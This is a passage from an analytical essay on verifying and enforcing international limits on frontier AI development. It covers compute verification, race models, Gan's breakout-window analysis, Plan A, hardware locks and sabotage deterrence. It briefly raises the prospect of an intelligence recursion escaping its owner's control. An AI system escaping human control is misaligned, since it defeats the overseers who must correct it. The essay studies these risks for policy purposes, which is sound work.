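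Hidden progress of this kind can undermine limits on what is visible. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips running for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. A country with 5,000 hidden chips would need about five and a half years to train it. But if better algorithms cut the required computing power by two-thirds each year, the same chips could complete a run started two years later in about 222 days. A limit based on computing power would therefore have to become stricter every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

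### Checking an agreement on AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into three tasks: finding the computers used for AI, checking that known computers aren't carrying out a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. It concentrates on limits on computing power because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a more direct rule. The table compares the main methods.

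| Method | What it could detect | What it exposes | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Little that is still secret | Analysts use both routinely, but not to enforce an AI treaty |
| Chip registers and location checks | Chips missing from declared sites | The size and location of a country's computing stock | In part, for export controls |
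| Devices that monitor traffic between chips | A large training run disguised as other work | Patterns of use, and more if someone tampers with the device | Not at scale between rivals |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | False records of what the chips did | The model and its training data, unless the check takes place in a secure facility | Only in small research demonstrations |
| Secure hardware that identifies the tested model | A safe model substituted for the real one | The model's abilities | Companies sell suitable hardware, but rival states haven't relied on it |
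| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and intentions | Whatever the person knows | Yes, in other fields |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip hasn't left the region, but not what it is being used for.

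Repeating parts of a training run comes closest to checking what the chips have done. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors redo the work between a few randomly chosen copies to see whether they get the same result. If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But chips don't always produce exactly the same numbers when they repeat a calculation. Inspectors who require an exact match will accuse honest developers, which raises f in the false-alarm condition, while those who allow too much variation will miss some cheating, which lowers d.

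*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers this problem and others, including hidden hardware flaws and repeated operations that make it harder to account for all of a developer's computing. It proposes combining six layers of verification to offset the weaknesses of each. Three methods that each catch 40% of violations would together catch 78%, as long as they fail for different reasons. But if each also has a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest state would have a 14% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to treat a single alarm as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of a breach.

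The trade-off is also harsher for AI than for missiles in one respect. Inspecting a missile doesn't give the inspector a copy of it, but a trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Methods that need access to the weights therefore depend on a secure facility from which neither side can steal them, and both sides would have to trust the equipment inside. Counting chips and measuring power use avoid this problem but reveal much less.

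People may be the best source of information on projects that use little equipment. A defector, for example, exposed Iraq's biological programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, which is difficult where the government could treat contact with foreign inspectors as treason. Evaluators inside a company could also see its unreleased models, but a rival state would have to trust their reports.

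Governments could plausibly use these methods together to police a limit on very large training runs within a few years, if they paid for the work and tested the methods against people trying to cheat. The methods are much less likely to work for a limit on research. Governments have barely begun official talks on either kind of limit. The comparison of testing methods that Bessent announced in November 2026 might help the United States and China agree on what to measure, but neither country would learn from it which models the other has.

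### Whether it helps to know how far a rival has got

Checking that a rival is keeping to a limit is different from learning how capable it is. Kreps argued that clearer knowledge of rivals' progress would make governments less likely to miscalculate. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and reaches a less reassuring conclusion.

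In the version with two teams, each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher skill minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, there is a 1 − s chance of a disaster, which is worth 0 to both teams. Winning safely is worth 1, and a safe win by the other team is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

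If both teams know that one leads by a gap of g, the leader can apply a safety level of at most g/e. If the leader applied more, the follower would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. For example, when e is 1 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If neither team knows even its own skill, both choose a safety level of μ/2e or 1, whichever is lower. The two-team case gives the following risks of disaster.

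| | Teams know neither skill level | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill varies moderately, high enmity (μ = 1, e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill varies a lot, high enmity (μ = 4, e = 1) | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Skill varies little, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The paper's surprising result is that total ignorance is the safest condition in every row. But governments and companies already know a good deal about their own abilities, so comparing the last two columns is more useful. Learning about the rival makes no difference in the first row, raises the risk in the second and lowers it in the third.

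In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager explain why learning about rivals' capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous. Rivals who discover that they are far apart have less reason to cut corners on safety, because the follower is unlikely to catch up, but those who discover that they are close compete harder. A close race is especially dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also allow for luck, so a small lead may make victory only somewhat more likely. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge, except in races where small leads are very decisive.

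Neither model includes an agreement to hold back, and both simplify a great deal, so they can't show whether the United States and China would be safer if they knew more about each other's progress. They do give a reason to separate information about progress from information about compliance. An inspector who reported only whether each side had stayed within a limit would expose fewer secrets and wouldn't tell two close rivals how close they were. Both governments would have to trust the inspector to keep everything else confidential, and Iraq's experience with the CIA gives them reason to doubt that.

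## Capability that is hard to reverse

An inspector's report of a breach helps only if it arrives while the other side can still respond. The time available depends on how hard the capability is to reverse, but "hard to reverse" can mean three separate problems.

Some capabilities can't be unlearned. After South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs, its engineers still knew how to build them. A lead can also become permanent, because a country that uses a new weapon to disarm its rival for good no longer has to worry that the rival will catch up. Restraint, however, may be easy to undo, because a government that has only switched off its centrifuges can switch them on again.

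Lasting knowledge can help an agreement because it lets a party that has been cheated return to the race. Restraint that is easy to undo also helps that party, but it helps a cheater just as much. The worst case is a quick breakout that gives the cheater a lead nobody else can close.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation in later rounds sustains restraint. That threat cannot deter a breakout that settles the contest, because no later rounds follow. Only a response that arrives before the breakout succeeds can deter it. If a breakout takes ten months and the victim needs two months to restart its own programme, the victim has to discover the breach within eight months.

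### The race to rebuild

Schelling's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) applied this reasoning to nuclear disarmament. Four former American officials, including Henry Kissinger, had called for abolishing nuclear weapons, and President Obama had endorsed the goal. Schelling complained that hardly anyone had asked whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than one with some.

Schelling doubted that a country with the necessary people, laboratories and materials could ever be wholly without the bomb. In 1976 he had compared asking whether India had the bomb to asking whether Switzerland has an army. He answered that Switzerland doesn't really have one, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The useful answer is a timetable of how many weapons a government could build and how soon. The United States took about five years to build its first two. Schelling thought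 India might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its staff and supplies.

Governments that disarmed would also suspect one another of keeping back some nuclear material. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. He thought a responsible government would make sure it had such material for an emergency and would have to assume that others had done the same.

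In a serious crisis, each country would then rush to rebuild. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories and demand surrender, or threaten to bomb them unless the rivals let its inspectors dismantle their programmes. A country with 1,000 warheads gains little by building ten more, but if nobody has any, the first ten might decide a war. So disarmament can raise T and lower S when governments are most afraid. Schelling expected them to keep rebuilding plans ready for immediate use and to have each other's facilities targeted in advance.

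He mentions two ways to calm such a world. Former nuclear powers could announce that they would rebuild as soon as anyone else did, which is a simple form of conditional restraint. Or, in a crisis, they could agree that each would build a small deterrent under the inspections already in place. Both depend on how quickly each country can rebuild, because a country that needs a year can't deter one that needs a month.

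Schelling makes a strong case that fast and unequal rebuilding would be dangerous. But he doesn't show that disarmament would be worse overall, because he doesn't estimate how often such crises would occur or compare them with the risk of accident and war among armed states. Governments could also slow rebuilding. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to increase the time the country would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

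Nuclear testing shows what happens when one side can easily abandon restraint but the other can recover the lost ground. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) discusses a pause in testing that the nuclear powers had kept for some time without signing anything. Schelling thought the pause probably held mainly because each side would resume testing if the other did. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, with dozens of atmospheric tests that it had prepared during the pause. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not begin a large atmospheric series until the following April. It lost several months, but no Soviet test could win the Cold War, so the threat to resume still had some force.

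### Catching a breakout in time

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models what an AI pause would need if a successful breakout gave the cheater a decisive advantage. A leader and a follower agree to stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. Either can secretly start again. If the other side finds out in time, it restarts too, and the race resumes.

Gan's payoffs are the same as those in the prisoner's dilemma example, but the model derives them from the stakes. Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the future at 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

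| Outcome for one country | Chance of survival × value − cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| T, when it alone advances | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C, when both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R, when both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S, when it alone pauses | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Let q be the probability that the other side discovers a breakout in time. The cheater gets R if that happens and T if it doesn't, so a country will comply if

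C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T,

which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

With these payoffs, q must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. This is the same as the minimum weight each side had to put on the next round in the repeated game. The prospect of timely discovery deters cheating here, as the prospect of a later round did in that game, because it could reduce the cheater's payoff from T to R.

Suppose monitoring would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month, and let w now stand for the response window in months. The chance that it discovers nothing within the window is e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

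m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w,

or 0.383 / w with the example payoffs. If the window is 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, which means that a discovery would take 31 months on average. This sounds far too slow, but it gives the cheater a 32% chance of ending up with 1.0 and a 68% chance of getting 3.2. That gamble is worth 2.5, the same as complying.

Neither side will accept monitoring that costs it more than its gain from the agreement, C − R = 1.5. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27m, where m is the rate of discoveries per month, so the highest rate either will accept is 0.056. Setting the two limits equal shows that an agreement is possible only if the window is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

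This standard deters a government that calculates correctly, but it doesn't protect the other side if a government cheats anyway. Such a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10% over 12 months, the two sides would need six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either would pay for.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Schelling observed in 1960 that technology can quickly make an arms agreement obsolete. A satellite that seems to provide friendly warning one year may look like an aid to surprise attack the next. In Gan's model, the agreement becomes obsolete even though neither side's best AI system changes.

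The follower starts six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has been getting 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. If the leader can restart at once, it has those 12 months to respond.

During the pause, both countries keep buying chips, for example to serve their customers. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats after two years therefore starts with the same models it had when the pause began, but four times the research capacity. Powell's commitment problem arises from a shift in power that everyone can see coming, but this shift wouldn't show up in the usual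 measure of power, the gap between the two countries' models. Inspectors would report the same gap throughout the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

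At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each side would get only 0.70 with monitoring, compared with 1.0 in a race. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months.

A treaty that required any breach to be detected within a year would be adequate on the first day, but not by month 12. If the follower began to cheat then, it would catch up with the leader in 8.61 months. Inspectors who found the breach after ten months would be too late, even though they had met the treaty's standard.

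The date depends heavily on a few inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The other side needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Both sides do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |

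In the row with cheaper monitoring, the length of the pause, 36 months, sets the date. A follower that cheated after month 31.8 couldn't catch up before the leader was due to restart.

Matched safety research makes the pause safer without making cheating safer. In Gan's simulations, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If it matched the leader during a three-year pause, the chance of catastrophe would fall by about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. A cheater would go back to its own safety programme, so T stays at 3.2. Cheating is then less tempting and the agreement is worth more, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months. The advantage disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. Inspectors would also have to distinguish safety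 research from capabilities research, which may be difficult when both involve experiments on powerful models.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower that does more of its own research relies less on copying, so it slows down less as it approaches the leader. If copying provides 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, it catches up in 7.6 months and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. An agreement would be possible at the start if monitoring cost half as much.

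The main example assumes a very weak follower, whose own research is as slow as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. A real rival that trains its own advanced models may well be stronger, so 12 months looks like a generous estimate of the time available.

If the two countries are exactly level, a cheater is ahead at once. An agreement can then hold only if a small lead isn't enough to win. Suppose a breakout becomes decisive when the cheater has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would have made in its first 12 months. A cheater that starts d months into the pause has more computing power and needs only

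w = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

The window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 months after one year and 3.9 months after two. The agreement lasts until month 12.4. If a nine-month lead is decisive, the agreement lasts until month 5.7, and if a six-month lead is decisive, it can't start.

One advantage of equality is that neither side is much more tempted to cheat than the other. Gan also considers a leader that expects to win 55% of the control in a race. The follower then gains less from the agreement, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8. A leader that wants a long pause may therefore have reason to offer the follower a larger share of what comes after the pause.

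### When the race is too dangerous to resume

A breakout can be deterred only if the cheater believes that the victim would restart. In the example this is believable, because restarting gives the victim 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But the more dangerous the race is, the less restarting is worth. With Gan's other values unchanged, R falls below S once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds about 53%. The game then becomes Chicken, because the victim would rather let the cheater win than join a race that will probably kill everyone, and monitoring cannot change that preference.

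The danger in Gan's simulations is well above this level. A race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a three-year pause that both sides keep. The threat to restart isn't believable at first, but safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and after 6.1 months the victim would be willing to restart. At month 10.4, the shrinking window makes monitoring too expensive, so an agreement is possible for only a little over four months. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause prevents less harm and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

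In the payoff table, a country has no reason to break out if it thinks advancing alone carries more than a 34% chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart is therefore needed most when the cheater thinks its own breakout is fairly safe but the victim thinks a race between the two would be deadly, as would happen if an overconfident government had a cautious rival.

Gan allows the victim only to restart fully or to wait. Real governments could also restart partially, impose sanctions or cut off the cheater's chip supply. These responses do less to restore the victim's position, but a cheater may find the threat of them more credible.

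### How far to trust the dates

Gan's paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports checking all of its output. The two conditions on monitoring are simple enough to confirm by hand, but the catch-up times depend on a longer chain of assumptions about how AI research speeds up.

Some of the conclusions don't depend much on those assumptions. If research capacity grows while the leader's best system stays the same, a later breakout will take less time. When Gan doubles the time that full-speed development would take to go from automating AI programming to surpassing the best human scientists, the agreement's last date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

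The payoffs have a much larger effect. Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. If T were 4.0 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be 12.5 months and the agreement could never begin. The figure of 18.9 months therefore illustrates how the parts of the model fit together, and a negotiator can't use it to estimate how long a real pause would last.

The model also assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms. If there is a 10% chance that a false alarm will end an agreement that both sides are keeping, C falls from 2.5 to about 2.35, the critical window rises to 9.8 months, and the agreement lasts about eight months. Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. If inspections also expose military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue, governments will agree to less monitoring.

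The most questionable assumption is that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower passes it. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the paused leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still surpasses the best human scientists first, at month 39.6. The follower loses its source of ideas once it is in front, and its own research is slow. A temporary lead would therefore matter only if it were useful in itself, for example by allowing a disarming attack. Fearon's doubts about such attacks on nuclear powers apply here too. If those doubts are justified, the victim has much more time than the table suggests.

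Other assumptions make the dates look too late. The leader could also cheat, and Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window shrinks too, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4. Gan also considers each period separately. Expecting to renew the agreement many times might give both sides more reason to comply, but Gan doesn't analyze that case.

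A shorter pause may still be worth having. In the simulations, a 12-month pause by both sides cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when one of them finishes development. If the follower's programme remains dangerous until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%.

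### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Plan A*, the most detailed proposal for a long slowdown. The scenario runs to 2040 and recommends what governments should do, without predicting that they will do it. Co-author Thomas Larsen explains in Axios' *First look* (2026) that under the plan, development would take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

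In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the best systems. Development stops in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and starts again in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and companies train models only in audited data centres.

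Plan A deliberately makes rivals nearly equal, which leaves each of them less time to respond. Under the formula for equal countries, if a 12-month lead is decisive and computing power doubles every six months, the window for responding is about 16 days after five years. To deter a breakout at that point, monitoring would have to detect a secret programme within about six weeks on average. That would take 13 times as much monitoring as the countries in Gan's example would pay for.

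The comparison is only rough. Doubling every six months for five years means a thousandfold increase, which electricity supplies and budgets might not allow. Gan's pause also begins at an earlier stage of AI development. The model takes the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the original danger of racing from the AI Futures Project's own work, so it isn't an independent test of the plan. Still, discovery within six weeks is a demanding standard that a verification plan can try to meet, and public research and audited data centres should make that easier.

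The advantage a cheater gains from growth in computing power also depends on which chips it can use. A comment on *additional research for plan a* cites a median estimate that a secret project would have the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, before allowing for the chance of detection. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. Under Gan's square-root rule, the secret project would work at about 12% of the speed of research using those 100 million chips. If it got no more chips, it would need over ten years to match a full-speed programme's first year of progress.

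The plan lets legal computing power grow partly for this reason. New algorithms are likely to leak to secret projects but chips aren't, so the plan favours making progress by adding chips. A government that secretly misused its declared data centres would still benefit from every chip added during the pause, but it would have to do so while inspectors were watching.

A government could also leave the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the computing power that builds up during a slowdown to dry tinder. If the agreement collapses, development could go much faster than it would have without one. For someone who thinks an ordinary race is 99% likely to kill everyone, this adds little risk. But if a shortage of computing power would have kept the ordinary race slow and its risk at 10%, the chips built up during the slowdown could cause the explosion in capability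 that the agreement was meant to prevent. Schelling's former nuclear powers had the same problem, but computing power doubles every six months and their means of rebuilding did not.

*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that a breakdown of the deal seems a bigger risk than secret projects and gets less attention than it should. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the authors' estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. If the risk were the same each year, the chance during a five-year pause would be about 28%. Friedman's main objection is that a scenario can't test a policy by assuming the political change that the policy needs.

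The plan addresses this with "mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China. China could stop the chips if it found that the United States had broken the deal. The arrangement is mutual, so each side could disable the other's computing power if it were willing to lose its own.

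Threatening to shut down AI on both sides could solve the problem of a race that is too dangerous to resume. In Gan's payoff table, an 80% chance of catastrophe reduces R, the payoff from racing, to −0.2, so the victim would rather wait and get 0.6. If a shutdown left each side with 0.8, the victim would prefer it to waiting, and the cheater would have to take the threat seriously. But if both economies depended so heavily on AI that a shutdown left each side with only 0.3, the victim would wait. The threat might therefore become less believable during a long and prosperous slowdown, as both economies came to depend more on AI.

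Someone also has to decide when to use it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes this stalemate in detail but barely covers how the parties would make decisions. If inspectors find an unexplained training run in 2037, the United States and China need an agreed way to decide whether it was a breach before one of them stops sending messages.

### Limiting the chips

The most direct way to keep the window open is to limit growth in computing power. The table applies Gan's formula to equal rivals, assuming a breakout is decisive once it has matched 12 months of full-speed progress. The last column keeps the original monitoring cost and payoffs.

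| Computing power doubles every | Window after two years (months) | Window after five years (months) | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9 | 0.5 | 12.4 |
| 12 months | 6.5 | 2.4 | 21.9 |
| 24 months | 8.7 | 5.3 | 41.0 |
| No growth | 12.0 | 12.0 | No limit |

Even slow growth would end the agreement before a five-year pause was over. A complete freeze would prevent this in the model, but better algorithms could still let a cheater do more with the same chips. A freeze would also deny both countries the benefits of using existing AI systems more widely, which lowers C. And if the agreement broke down, a country that had complied would have fewer chips to help it outpace a secret project.

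*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research, while people keep access to safe current applications. A limit on training runs controls how people use chips, but on its own it doesn't stop them from accumulating chips that could train a much larger model if the agreement failed.

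A government could instead try to slow its rival before any agreement. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as export controls on chips might do, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's ideas lengthens it to 14.9 months. Secrecy about algorithms therefore gives the leader more time than this restriction on hardware. Plan A gives up that time by publishing research, in the hope of making cheating easier to see.

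Chips could also be built to resist a breakout. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe AI chips with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and enforces agreed rules. A tamper-resistant case would protect the chip and the second processor. A cheater would first have to defeat these protections on many chips, giving the other side time to find out. If defeating them took two months, the agreement in Gan's main example would last until about month 28 instead of month 18.9.

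Neither government would trust locks designed by the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same chip, which would lock down if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest that each bloc could build the cases for the other's chips, so that both would want to make the cases hard to open. They think existing commercial security features would often be too weak, because the designers of those features expected less determined attackers.

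Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for hidden changes. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and would almost certainly catch anyone who altered the 100,000 needed for a very large training run. But stealing a finished model may require compromising only one chip, so the locks are better at slowing a rival that has to train a new system than a rival that can copy an existing one. The locks also do nothing about the many chips that companies have already sold without them.

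## Restraint enforced by the threat of sabotage or attack

In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breakout can only restart its own programme or wait. A real country could also try to disable its rival's programme. If both sides expect this, each might hold back without trusting the other, because it would lose its project if it raced.

A preventive attack aims to weaken a rival before a conflict that may never come. Powell and Fearon explained why a state might attack a rival whose power is growing. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, add that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to invest in weapons, and that a rival can try to deter that investment.

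### War on suspicion

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state finds attack attractive when the shift in power it expects outweighs the losses it expects from war. If the state can see its rival's investments perfectly, the rival knows that building the weapon would bring an attack, so it doesn't build and there is no war. If the rival can build in secret, it may be tempted to present the finished weapon as a fait accompli, and the first state may attack without proof that the weapon is being built.

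Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon would transfer 30 from A to B, and that B loses 5 by building it. An attack by A destroys any programme B has, but A loses 12 and B loses 20. If A is certain that B is building the weapon, it attacks, because it would lose 30 otherwise. If A is unsure, it attacks when it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B is building, because its expected loss from not attacking is then at least 12.

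Now suppose A would find proof of a secret programme only 20% of the time. If A attacked only with proof, B would gain 15 on average by building, but if B always built, A would always attack. In equilibrium, B builds 45% of the time, and A attacks 75% of the time when it has found no proof.

| Chance that A finds proof of a secret programme | How often B builds | How often A attacks without proof |
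|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 83% |
| 20% | 45% | 75% |
| 40% | 53% | 50% |
| Above 50% | Never | Never |

In the first three rows, 60% of the attacks without proof hit a B that isn't building anything. This share rises if A loses less by attacking. If A loses only 6, it will attack on a 20% suspicion, and 80% of its attacks without proof will be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that aren't arming.

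Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. American officials expected a quick victory and feared what Saddam Hussein might do with a nuclear weapon, so under the model even a modest suspicion was enough to prompt an attack. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had warned in September 2002 against waiting for a smoking gun that might be a mushroom cloud. Inspectors who returned to Iraq that November found no active nuclear programme, nor did the Americans who searched after the invasion.

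The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits the model only if fear of weapons drove the decision to invade, which historians still dispute. But it shows that giving up a weapon doesn't always protect a threatened state from attack, since Iraq had no nuclear programme when it was invaded.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the threat of preventive attack to AI. It proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project.

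The threat of sabotage or attack is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. Such a project might give its owner a lead that nobody could close. It might also escape its owner's control, so even the owner's allies would have reason to fear it.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether it needs to go further.

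The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formula to explain why this kind of deterrence might not work for AI. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy, which is worth V to the attacker. If it fails, the attacker suffers retaliation worth D, and it pays I either way. The strike is worthwhile only if

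V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π.

If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has a 10% chance of success, V must exceed 910. At a 90% chance, V need only exceed about 12. A strike is therefore less tempting when retaliation is more certain. But in the paper's model of the AI race, the winner dominates its rival in every field, so the loser can't retaliate and any threat has to take effect before the project succeeds. Fearon argues that nuclear forces would survive, which casts doubt on this assumption. If he is right, a rival has time to wait for better evidence.

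Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are easy to find and hard to protect. To make it more stable, they recommend inspections, data centres far from cities, and talks about which projects would provoke sabotage. They also recommend that states not harden their projects against attack.

Rivals plausibly have the means to damage each other's AI projects, but the threat mostly doesn't seem to restrain them yet. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who argue for deterrence in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress.

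### Seeing a project and stopping it

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either superpower could detect a dangerous project in time. He notes that chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but better algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals' models. The United States might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips and attacking what turns out to be a national cloud computing service.

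More spying might prevent such mistakes, but spies who can judge how far a project has progressed can also steal its secrets. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side strikes early because it thinks the other is about to strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come with any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They add that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. Their first point holds if states would attack threatening projects even without MAIM. If they wouldn't, a policy of sabotage turns an intelligence error that might have been harmless into a cause of war. Their second point depends on how soon the rival notices the recursion, because the time available to respond starts running when the recursion begins.

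Sabotage also might not stop a project for long. Developers keep earlier copies of their models, and they can move training elsewhere and rebuild damaged data centres. MIRI reports that American and Chinese players in two AI tabletop exercises commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides without halting either. These games are weak evidence, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently.

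Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may give a state little reason to halt its own AI project, because the state loses the project whether it halts or a rival destroys it.

Sabotage has to succeed more often to deter racing if it only causes delay. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a state gets 2.5 for holding back and 3.2 for racing if sabotage fails. Suppose successful sabotage returns the state to mutual restraint, minus 0.1 for wasted work, for a payoff of 2.4. Sabotage then has to succeed at least 88% of the time to deter racing. If the attacker also inflicts enough other damage to reduce that payoff to 1.0, a success rate of 32% is enough. MIRI likewise argues that if sabotage only causes delay, the attacker has to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

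Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing every project. A determined state would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. If it hardened its facilities and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also know that it was belligerent. Delay could be valuable if both sides used the time to make AI safer, but hardening is weak evidence of belligerence, because a peaceful state also wants to keep out thieves and saboteurs.

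### Drawing the line

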